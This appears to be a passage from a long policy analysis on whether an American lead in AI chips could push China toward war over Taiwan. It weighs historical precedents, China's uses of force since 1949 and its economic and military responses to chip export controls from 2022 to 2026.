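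A few months before the First World War, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. By Jagow's later account, Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still more or less hold its own. Jagow did not agree to start one, but after the assassination at Sarajevo the German government encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and accepted the risk that Russia would fight. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, later conceded that the war had in a sense been preventive.

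Historians still argue over how much Germany's fear of Russia mattered compared with its ambition or its need to support Austria-Hungary. On any of these accounts, the fear made a crisis that had another cause more dangerous, because leaders who expected war anyway had less reason to avoid it in the summer of 1914.

A Chinese general might similarly favor war because he believed American AI would soon make a landing on Taiwan impossible, even if he did not care about chip supply. A dispute over Taiwanese independence or a collision at sea could then trigger the war, as the assassination in Sarajevo did in 1914.

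### Soviet computing under CoCom

The Soviet Union is the better precedent for a long technological lag. From 1949, the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal arrangement that lasted until 1994. Its export control lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools.

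Two estimates of the resulting gap are hard to reconcile. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the Defense Department official who ran the controls as saying in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that theft had reduced the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

In computers, at least, American intelligence thought the Soviets were falling further behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more for internal memory and over ten for high-performance magnetic storage, and forecast that it would grow slightly by the end of the decade. Another CIA assessment partly blamed the Soviet bloc's decision to copy IBM's designs. The bloc's general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and the CIA expected the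 need to stay compatible with IBM to lengthen the lag.

Moscow never used force to break the embargo or to destroy the industries that were outpacing its own. One reason is that it could steal Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology, and a CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the country's militarily significant Western technology. The Soviets also bought equipment, including advanced milling machines from Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg that their shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. And because they had a nuclear arsenal, lagging in computing did not leave them open to invasion.

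An attack would not have fixed the Soviet Union's underlying weakness either. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the country fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained, and that China is much better at this. China therefore has more hope of catching up peacefully than the Soviet Union had, which is a reason to expect restraint.

The Soviet case is reassuring but an imperfect precedent. The early 1980s were tense, and the KGB was watching for signs of an American nuclear first strike. The important chip factories were in the United States or in countries under its formal protection, and Moscow did not claim that territory as Beijing claims Taiwan. The Soviet leadership also never faced a rival close to AGI. The closest parallel was President Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield, which threatened to weaken the Soviet deterrent. Moscow responded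 with arms control proposals and work on countermeasures.

CoCom's history also suggests how the chip controls could come to resemble the 1941 embargo, because its lists tended to grow after crises. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. If a confrontation over Taiwan led to a much broader ban on trade with China, Beijing might face a sudden loss like Japan's.

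### Strikes on nuclear programmes, considered and carried out

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it knew the Soviet Union wanted them. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman did not attempt this. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning western Europe. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

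The US nuclear monopoly is relevant to Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than its rival. The United States let its monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

China's programme led to a similar debate. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop China's bomb or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without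 provocation. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium, so the United States might well have bombed the wrong sites.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs and that striking it once it was running could spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States briefly held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

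Israel's 1981 air raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions was much less clear. Saddam Hussein then expanded the nuclear programme in secret and moved it to uranium enrichment, which was harder to find. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. A Chinese strike on Taiwan's chip factories might likewise destroy them without ending China's rivals' efforts to make advanced chips.

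### Comparing the cases

The table describes each choice roughly as the government making it saw it at the time.

| Case | Speed of loss | Alternatives to force | Chance that force would work | Expected retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Fast: oil for under two years | Leave China and Indochina to regain trade | Good for seizing oil, poor for winning a long war | A long war with a much stronger country | War, then defeat |
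| Germany, 1914 | Two or three years | More arms, better relations with Russia or Britain | Fair, if France fell within weeks | War with Russia and France, perhaps Britain | War, then defeat |
| Soviet Union under CoCom | Slow: decades | Theft, purchases, copying | Almost none | Nuclear war | No attack |
| United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | A few years | Alliances, more bombs | Low | Invasion of western Europe | No attack |
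| United States and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64 | About a year | Deterrence | Good for a delay, poor for a lasting halt | Fighting in Asia, perhaps Soviet involvement | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Months | Diplomacy, sabotage | High against the reactor, uncertain against the programme | Limited, with Iraq at war | Air strike, then a secret programme |

These six cases cannot be used to estimate the probability of an attack. They are well-known episodes picked to include both attack and restraint, so the even split between the two does not show how often attacks happen. The table also lists four possible explanations for only six outcomes, so several accounts would fit equally well.

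A great power can endure decades of technology denial and a growing lag without attacking, as the Soviet Union did. Japan went to war even though it expected to fight a far stronger enemy, so that prospect does not always prevent a war. Expected retaliation does not distinguish the attackers from the governments that held back, since Japan and Germany both knew they were risking a major war. Unlike the governments that held back, they believed that war was coming anyway and that they would be weaker when it came. Israel's leaders had a similar fear about a future Iraqi bomb. Signs that China's leaders had come to think this way about the United States would be more alarming than a further increase in the American share of the world's chips.

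## China's use of force since 1949

China's own wars show what its leaders have done when they thought time was against them. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, in *Windows and War* (2006), argued that Beijing tends to fight when it sees a window of vulnerability opening or a window of opportunity closing. A window of vulnerability opens when a state expects to become easier to attack or coerce. Most scholars who have studied the matter reach a similar conclusion, according to *What Will Drive China to War?*

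The losses that led China to fight were mostly unlike falling behind in AI, so they give less support than they first seem to for the argument that a Western lead in AI chips would provoke Chinese military action.

### Counting disputes and uses of force

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel, 2008) counts 23 territorial disputes between China and other governments from 1949 to 2005. China used force on 16 occasions, across six of these disputes, and offered concessions in 17 disputes. The two groups overlap because China fought over its eastern border with the Soviet Union and its land border with Vietnam, then later settled both disputes. Five of the 16 occasions involved Taiwan and four involved India. China seized less than 3 percent of the land it had contested.

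China mostly compromised with weak neighbours such as Burma and Kazakhstan, and fought those strong enough to threaten its claims. Fravel attributes this pattern to bargaining power, which depends on how much of the disputed land a state holds and how much military power it can use there. When an opponent's moves reduce China's bargaining power, China becomes more likely to use force, either to take land or to show resolve.

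Christensen looks at China's overall position in the world, so his account implies that an American lead in AI could open a window of vulnerability simply by making China weaker. Fravel is concerned with the local military balance. On his account, the lead could open such a window only if it changed the balance around Taiwan, for instance by helping the island's defenders find and sink landing ships.

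Fravel's explanation, declining bargaining power, can account for at most 11 of the 16 uses of force. He attributes three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s to wider rivalries, finds the evidence inconclusive for China's 1994 occupation of a reef, and treats the island fighting of 1950–54 as a continuation of the civil war.

A further problem is that historians study military build-ups with hindsight, knowing which ones were followed by a crisis. Fravel includes the American sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992 among the causes of a crisis that began three years later. Yet American troop numbers on Taiwan also rose after 1965 without causing a crisis, presumably because the troops were supporting the war in Vietnam. Someone watching the build-up of American data centres today can't know whether a crisis will follow.

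Alastair Iain Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998) uses a broader measure, counting disputes that involved threats or displays of force as well as those that involved its use. Before the 1990s, China was involved in more of these disputes than any major power except the United States. Johnston warns that this does not make China the second most aggressive, since the count includes disputes that other states started. But once in a dispute, China reached significantly higher levels of hostility than average. Its rate fell to 0.3 disputes a year in the early 1990s, the lowest of the major powers, although Johnston considers the numbers too small to show a trend.

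Together, the two studies suggest that China uses force selectively but is more willing than most states to escalate a confrontation. This would make a coast guard quarantine of Taiwan riskier than it appears.

### The main cases

| Case | Trigger | Trend Beijing feared | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | American-led forces advancing towards the Chinese border | A lasting American threat on its border | Push them back, if possible out of Korea |
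| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Talks on a US–Taiwan defence treaty | Permanent separation of Taiwan under American protection | Prevent the treaty and take some coastal islands |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Failed diplomacy with Taipei and Washington | More American forces and missiles on Taiwan | Test American resolve and rally support at home |
| India, 1962 | New Indian posts on disputed land | Further losses while China was weak at home | Stop the advance and stabilise the border |
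| Soviet border, 1969 | Aggressive Soviet patrols | A growing Soviet army nearby | Deter further pressure |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia | Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia | Punish Vietnam and deter both |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | An American visa for Taiwan's president | A drift towards formal independence with American support | Deter Taipei and Washington |

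The Korean War is the clearest case of China attacking a much stronger country. China entered the war in 1950 without nuclear weapons, which the United States already had. Christensen (2001), in *Posing Problems without Catching Up*, compares China's attack with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. One estimate put Japan's war potential in 1937 at less than a tenth of America's, and Christensen thinks China was in a much worse position in 1950 than Japan had been in 1941. But Chinese leaders had come to see war as unavoidable and hoped a sudden offensive would improve their long-term position.

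The Taiwan crises of the 1950s were more limited. In July 1954 Mao Zedong told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to find a way to wreck a planned defence treaty between the United States and Taiwan. In September China began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwan-held island just off the Chinese coast. The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty in December anyway. Beijing found out in 1957 about an American plan to station Matador missiles with nuclear warheads in Taiwan, and in August 1958 it shelled Jinmen again. Mao chose that month partly to build support for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform the economy, and not just to respond to American moves.

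In 1962 China faced pressure from India, which had set up 36 new posts in the western part of the disputed border and taken about 3,000 square kilometres. China was recovering from famine, facing unrest in Xinjiang and expecting a possible attack from Taiwan. Its leaders thought that outsiders were exploiting its weakness. They launched a large offensive in October and announced a withdrawal the next month. According to a Chinese diplomat, Mao expected the attack to bring ten years of stability, but the next serious clash came five years later.

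In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island. The Soviet Union had by then doubled its infantry divisions in the region, and it had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous year. The ambush risked nuclear war with a far stronger opponent, and Moscow considered striking China's nuclear sites. Soviet deployments kept growing afterwards, but border patrols became less assertive.

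China went to war with Vietnam ten years later mainly to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion. The two countries' disputed border had little to do with it, so Fravel leaves the war out of his count. The war is perhaps the best support for Christensen's broader version of the argument, because Beijing was worried about its position in the region.

By 1995 China's main worry was Taiwan's politics. Support for independence had risen from 8 to 27 percent in five years as the island became a democracy, and President Lee Teng-hui was seeking more international recognition. After Washington let Lee visit the United States, China held large exercises and fired missiles near the island. The tests of March 1996 effectively blockaded its two main ports. Johnston reports that many Chinese analysts privately concluded that the exercises had increased Lee's vote and frightened China's neighbours. Some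 thought the only benefit was that future Chinese threats would be more credible.

Force thus often failed to stop the trend that had alarmed Beijing, but China used it again anyway. Most of the seven operations were meant to change an opponent's mind, which shelling an island or firing missiles into the sea could do without destroying anything China wanted to keep. None was intended to cripple a rival's technology.

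### Military decline, sovereignty and technological loss

The argument that a Western chip lead would provoke China tends to merge three reasons for using force: a worsening military balance, a challenge to sovereignty, and an economic or technological loss. A worsening military balance mattered most in 1950, 1969 and 1979, and a challenge to sovereignty mattered most in 1995–96. Both were important in 1954, 1958 and 1962. Economic or technological loss does not appear on its own in any of these cases.

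China's seizure of the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in January 1974 comes closest to being an exception. Interest in offshore oil had made small islands in the South China Sea more valuable. In 1973 South Vietnam awarded eight exploration contracts to Western companies, drilled successfully for oil and surveyed the seabed around the Paracels. A Chinese staff officer later accused South Vietnam of trying to plunder China's maritime resources.

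But here too, oil was only one factor. The Philippines had occupied five islands and reefs in the nearby Spratlys in 1970–71, and South Vietnam took six more in August 1973, while China held none. The clash in the Paracels came after South Vietnam's navy evicted Chinese fishermen, and Fravel thinks China probably had not planned it, because its ships came from distant bases. Oil made the islands more valuable, but the fight was over who owned them. The chip boom could similarly raise the stakes in Taiwan without being the reason for a war.

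China has also suffered large technological losses without attacking anyone to reverse them. The United States imposed a near-total trade embargo during the Korean War and kept it until 1971. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers, leaving many industrial projects unfinished. Western governments banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. In most of these cases China was too weak to use force to recover what it had lost, so the cases are only modest evidence about what a stronger China would do. They still count against the idea that denying China technology is enough by itself to lead to war.

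Recent writing on China's closing window usually treats chips as one of several pressures. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) discusses four variables that might lead China to stop putting off an invasion: the end of the silicon shield, the formulas that have kept Taiwan's status ambiguous, the Communist Party's legitimacy and a closing window of opportunity. China Focus' *Is Now the “Best Window” for Military Unification with Taiwan?* describes Chinese analysts who favour acting soon, but their reasoning starts with election results and a strengthening local identity in Taiwan.

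An American lead in AI could still cause a war by shifting the military balance around Taiwan against China. There is closer precedent for a second possible path, in which dependence on Taiwan's chips leads Washington to promise again, as it did in 1954, to defend the island, and Beijing sees that promise as a challenge to its sovereignty.

American reassurance has also worked better on sovereignty than it probably would on AI. In June 1962, when Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to invade the mainland, an American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support an attack, and the crisis passed. When Taiwan's presidents described the island as a separate state in 1999 and 2002, the United States quickly restated its one-China policy, and Beijing did not use force. These statements required little of Washington, and China could check them against what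 the United States did next. A promise not to exploit a future AI would be much harder to check.

### Does the record still apply?

When China fought in 1950, 1962 and 1969, it was poor and isolated and had little foreign trade to lose, whereas it now has a great deal. Idomoto (2025), in *Capabilities, Costs, and Constraints*, argues that conquest has become more costly and less profitable for trading countries, and finds that China has not expanded its territorial claims as it has grown stronger. The paper also measures the threat each country faces by adding up the strength of its potential opponents, adjusted for distance. By this measure, East Asia's average threat level has fallen since the Cold War and is lower than in most other regions.

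This is more reassuring for Japan or Indonesia than for Taiwan. Beijing doesn't need a new claim to attack Taiwan, and a regional average that includes Australia is weak evidence about an island 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Idomoto notes that states seizing territory since 1945 have usually chosen small, uninhabited places, unlike Taiwan, to avoid a major war.

Zhang (2019) finds that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s but has relied mainly on non-military tools since 2007, even though its forces are much stronger. The older pattern seems to continue in a milder form. *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel, 2016) examines a dispute over islands that Japan controls and China claims. China escalated there after Japan detained a fishing vessel in 2010 and bought three of the islands in 2012, because these acts threatened China's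 already weak position. China still responds to such challenges, but it now has more ways to do so without fighting.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, but this is weaker evidence that it will avoid one in the future than it appears. Even with an annual risk of 2.7 percent, the rate implied by Allison's historical rivalries, China would have had about a 28 percent chance of avoiding a major war for those 47 years. Germany had gone 43 years without a great-power war when it entered one in 1914.

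China's larger nuclear arsenal could make it either less or more likely to use force than its record suggests. The arsenal makes China less vulnerable to American coercion, which should reduce one of the fears that led it to fight in the past. It could also make Chinese leaders more confident that the United States would stay out of a war over Taiwan. In interviews Christensen conducted before 2001, Chinese experts disagreed about whether a handful of American deaths would make the United States withdraw or whether it would take as many as 10,000.

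The most important change may be that China's military position around Taiwan is much stronger than it was in 1996. If Fravel is right, a government whose position is improving can wait, and the recent drills around Taiwan do not necessarily mean that China has stopped waiting. An American lead in AI would become dangerous if Chinese commanders thought it was about to reverse thirty years of military gains. Falling behind in the number of chips would not necessarily reverse those gains, especially while China was still adding ships and missiles.

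Such judgements can also change quickly. In June 2000 a Chinese government analyst told Christensen that war over Taiwan was nearly inevitable within several years, and most of the other people he interviewed were only a little more hopeful. By January 2001 the military balance had hardly changed, but the mood in Beijing had improved because Taiwan's new president was unpopular and struggling with a weak economy.

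## China's responses to chip controls since 2022

The United States tightened its chip controls five times between October 2022 and September 2025, and loosened them twice. This period is a rough test of whether losing access to chips pushes China towards force. Beijing retaliated after most of the tightenings, and faster over time, but it used mineral export restrictions, investigations and state funding rather than military force.

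| Date | Chip measure | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December, barred Micron's memory from critical infrastructure in May 2023, required licences for gallium and germanium exports from that August |
| 17 October 2023 | Controls extended to chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Announced licences for graphite exports three days later, banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in December |
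| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and 140 more organisations added | Banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States the next day, opened an antitrust case against Nvidia within a week |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China | Protested, but did nothing clearly tied to it |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws, urged companies not to buy the chip |
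| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Greatly expanded its rare-earth controls on 9 October, opened an antitrust case against Qualcomm |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales | Held back import approval until August 2026 |
| 9 November 2026 | Suspension of the affiliates rule extended | Extended its own suspensions the same day |
| 16–17 November 2026 | New US export rules, and Nvidia stops shipping to China | Extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban on 24 November |

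It is not always clear what prompted China's export controls. China imposed its first licensing rules on rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs and before Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction. China announced the gallium and germanium licences three days after the Netherlands published controls on chipmaking equipment, so they may have been a response to the Dutch as much as to the United States.

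### Minerals as the main weapon

China took 269 days to answer the October 2022 controls with restrictions on minerals. Its response took three days in 2023, one in 2024 and nine in 2025. The measures also grew harsher. China first required licences to export gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and then banned their export to American buyers. In its rare-earth rules of October 2025, it claimed authority over some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The United States claims a similar power over foreign chips made with American technology.

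The two governments then traded concessions on these measures. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. On the day that extension took effect, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that sales to American military users are still forbidden.

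China's rare-earth controls have worked quite well for Beijing. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that they scared Washington into seeking a technological détente. Bresnick thinks seeking détente is a mistake, but Washington's response suggests that China can get concessions on chips without using military force.

China's mineral leverage may not last. If the United States and its allies open enough mines and refineries outside China, it will lose its most effective peaceful reply to chip controls. A later round of controls could then be more dangerous than earlier ones, even if it were no stricter.

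### Companies, money and ways around the controls

China has also put pressure on American companies. Micron lost customers in 2023, and in September 2025 Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. In April 2025 China banned exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations. It has since suspended the ban, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China can easily adjust or reverse such measures, which makes them useful in negotiations.

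State funding is harder to treat as a response to the controls because it began much earlier. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and added a third round of about $47 billion in May 2024. Despite this funding, China has not closed the gap in AI chips, though Bresnick credits Chinese companies with progress in high-bandwidth memory.

ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in other countries' data centres, and smugglers bring more chips into China. A Chinese leader worried about falling behind therefore has several partial remedies to try before considering an attack.

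Beijing has discouraged purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. Bresnick reports that the government told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and told chip factories to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Officials wanted AI companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. They were considering H200 imports for advanced research, but had not approved any by June 2026.

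Approvals began in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), or roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. The company then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said this cast doubt on the whole licensing arrangement. A week later, Beijing extended the gallium and germanium suspension, which seems conciliatory.

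Beijing apparently expects to lose its foreign supplies, a danger sign in Copeland's theory, but it has responded by trying to depend on them less. That takes years, and Bresnick thinks China will still need American chips for its most demanding work in the meantime.

### The October 2026 draft rules

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of its own AI technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to the official catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The list also includes design techniques for stacked AI chips, which can help make up for older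 manufacturing equipment.

China's proposed export controls do not restrict some services. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving customers access to it. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft was released. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

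Even if the rules are partly a bargaining tool, they seem inconsistent with the idea that China thinks it is losing, because a government that wants to stop its AI from leaking abroad presumably believes that some of it is worth copying. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country had gone from relying on imported technology to both importing and exporting it.

### Drills around Taiwan

China can retaliate economically and still apply military pressure, and it has held much larger exercises around Taiwan since 2022 than it did before. The table lists the main ones and two large naval deployments that Beijing never announced as exercises.

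| Exercise | Beijing's stated reason | Political event | Nearest chip measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Response to an American visit | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just been to Taipei | First US controls, two months later |
| April 2023, Joint Sword | Warning to separatists and foreign forces | President Tsai Ing-wen had met Pelosi's successor in California | Japan's plan for equipment controls, eight days earlier |
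| August 2023 | The same | Vice-President William Lai had just returned from a trip through the United States | October 2023 controls, two months later |
| May 2024, Joint Sword-2024A | Punishment for separatist acts | Lai had become president three days before | December 2024 controls, six months later |
| October 2024, Joint Sword-2024B | Warning to separatists | Lai's National Day speech | December 2024 controls, seven weeks later |
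| December 2024, unannounced | None | Lai had stopped in Hawaii and Guam | December 2024 controls, one week earlier |
| April 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A | Warning to separatists | Lai had called China a hostile foreign force | H20 restriction, about a week later |
| December 2025, Justice Mission 2025 | Warning to separatists and outside forces | Washington had approved a record arms sale to Taiwan | H200 decision, three weeks earlier |
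| November 2026, unannounced | Routine training | A summit in Shenzhen and Taiwanese local elections were approaching | Taiwan's plan to prosecute chip smugglers, about two weeks earlier |

None of the seven military exercises that Beijing has announced since August 2022 came within 60 days after the United States tightened its chip controls, which it did five times. Those 60-day windows cover only about 19 percent of the period, so seven exercises held on random dates would all have fallen outside them about 23 percent of the time. On its own, the lack of overlap is weak evidence against a link between the controls and the exercises.

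The timing of the exercises fits political events much better than it fits chip controls. All seven exercises came within three weeks after a political event that angered Beijing, five of them within four days. Even if these three-week windows had covered half of the period, the probability of all seven falling inside them by chance would be under 1 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for the political explanation, because people look for a provocation after seeing an exercise.

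The most plausible example of a military response to chip controls came in December 2024, when China deployed about 90 navy and coast guard ships a week after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. But Taiwan's President Lai had also just passed through American territory, and Beijing had already responded to the chip controls with its mineral ban. A deployment of that size also probably took more than a week to plan.

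The level of everyday military activity also fits the political explanation. Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence zone an average of 319 times a month from May 2024, when Lai took office, to the end of 2025, according to Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. That was 129 percent more than the monthly average from January 2022 to April 2024, which included the first two rounds of chip controls.

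### When chips and politics pointed in different directions

Two episodes in late 2025 are more informative than the averages. In the first, in October, China had reasons to be angry about chips but fewer than usual to be angry about Taiwan. Washington had just issued the affiliates rule, and Beijing retaliated strongly by restricting rare earth exports. The "A" in Strait Thunder-2025A had led many observers to expect a second exercise after Lai's National Day speech, as had happened in 2024, but Beijing did not hold one. Lin and colleagues think one likely reason was that Lai left out his usual statement that Taiwan and China are "not subordinate to each other". They also note that the Trump administration was dealing cautiously with Taiwan.

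China had shown military restraint after an earlier tightening of chip controls, but in December 2025 it held a large exercise around Taiwan soon after a chip concession. Trump had just decided to let China buy a much better Nvidia chip, but his administration then approved $11.1 billion in arms for Taiwan. China responded with Justice Mission 2025, which rehearsed a blockade and covered a larger area than any other named exercise of recent years. Rockets landed closer to the island than before, and the exercise disrupted 857 international flights.

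Japan provides a similar comparison. When it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, China responded mainly with economic and diplomatic measures. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese use of naval force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China then sent more than 100 ships into the region's seas, its fighters locked their radar onto Japanese aircraft, and its bombers flew toward Tokyo with Russian bombers. The contrast is imperfect because Japan's defence ministry recorded more days of Chinese naval presence nearby in 2023 than in either 2024 or 2025.

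The latest deployment is harder to interpret. A senior Taiwanese official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 vessels in early November 2026 and practised attacks on cities. The official called this "silent intimidation" before major international meetings (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the deployment was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise.

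The timing of the flights again suggests that China takes politics into account. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts 294 Chinese sorties around Taiwan that month, the most of any month in 2026 but 27 percent fewer than in November 2025. Sorties fell to about four a day around the Shenzhen summit, which Trump was due to attend, and to none on 28 November, when Taiwan voted.

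### Taiwan's own chip controls

Taiwan's chip controls give China more reason to retaliate than Washington's do, because they challenge its claim of sovereignty as well as restricting its access to technology. Beijing sees them as a provincial government helping a foreign power to restrict the rest of the country.

In June 2025 Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, so Taiwanese companies need permission to do business with them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". China held no named military exercise near Taiwan for the next six months, and 5.4 percent fewer Chinese flights entered Taiwan's air defence zone between May and December 2025 than in the same period a year earlier.

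Sending AI chips to China without permission is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so when the authorities first detained suspected smugglers, in May 2026, they had to accuse them of falsifying documents. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that officials were considering controls on sales to every customer in China as part of trade talks with the United States. By October the government planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, with up to five years in prison for smuggling them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the government was also planning to align its rules with Washington's claim over foreign-made goods.

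Beijing treated Taiwan's plan to tighten controls on AI chip exports to mainland China as a sovereignty issue. Chen Binhua, spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said the plan would show that Taiwan's leaders were pursuing economic decoupling to win American support for a "secessionist agenda". The remarks reported in Taiwan Sun's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland* contained no military threat and were otherwise about business. Chen predicted that the controls would damage Taiwan's own chip industry, praised China's progress in chips and AI, and invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland.

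The large deployment of November 2026 came soon after the October announcement, so a connection is possible. The officials who described the deployment linked it to the coming summits, not to chips. Exports of AI servers are also less visible than a president's speech or a foreign leader's visit, and easier for Beijing to ignore.

Enforcement could make chip controls harder for Beijing to ignore. A trial of mainland Chinese buyers in a Taiwanese court would turn a technical rule into a public dispute over whose law applies. Beijing has held military exercises in response to acts it considers separatist, and it could do so again if it came to see chip enforcement that way.

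Taiwan's government seems aware of the risks of using chip exports to pressure other countries. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its de facto embassy there, then reversed the decision two days later.

### How far the record can be stretched

None of the five rounds of tighter chip controls drew a clear military response from China. This makes it very unlikely that tighter controls automatically trigger one, but five cases are too few to show that the risk is small. If each round had independently carried a 45 percent chance of provoking a military response, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

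Beijing's stated reasons for its military exercises are also weak evidence. China has a strong incentive to call an exercise a warning to separatists, because that supports its claim to Taiwan, and little incentive to admit alarm about American AI. The exercises also train its forces for a blockade, whatever the reason for holding them. The best evidence that China is preparing to attack chip factories would be in war plans and target lists, which outsiders cannot see.

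China is also making a wider range of operations around Taiwan routine, including coast guard activity east of the island, according to analysts in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026). Connell counts two coast guard patrols there in November 2026. If such patrols become normal, the first days of a quarantine might look much like routine activity, and it would be hard to tell whether a chip measure had contributed to the quarantine.

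Most importantly, the closing-window argument is about a Chinese leadership that thinks it is falling irrevocably behind, and China's leaders have not thought that at any point since 2022. If they had believed the race was nearly lost, they probably would not have spent the first half of 2026 turning away Nvidia's H200 chips.

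## What Chinese leaders and strategists say

Chinese leaders cite sovereignty when they explain why they might use force against Taiwan. Chips do not appear in the law that authorises force, in the government's 2022 white paper on Taiwan, or in the official accounts of Xi Jinping's talks with President Trump in Beijing and Washington in 2026. This omission is to be expected if Beijing's aims are political, but a government that secretly planned to attack chip factories would probably not mention them either.

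### When Chinese law allows force

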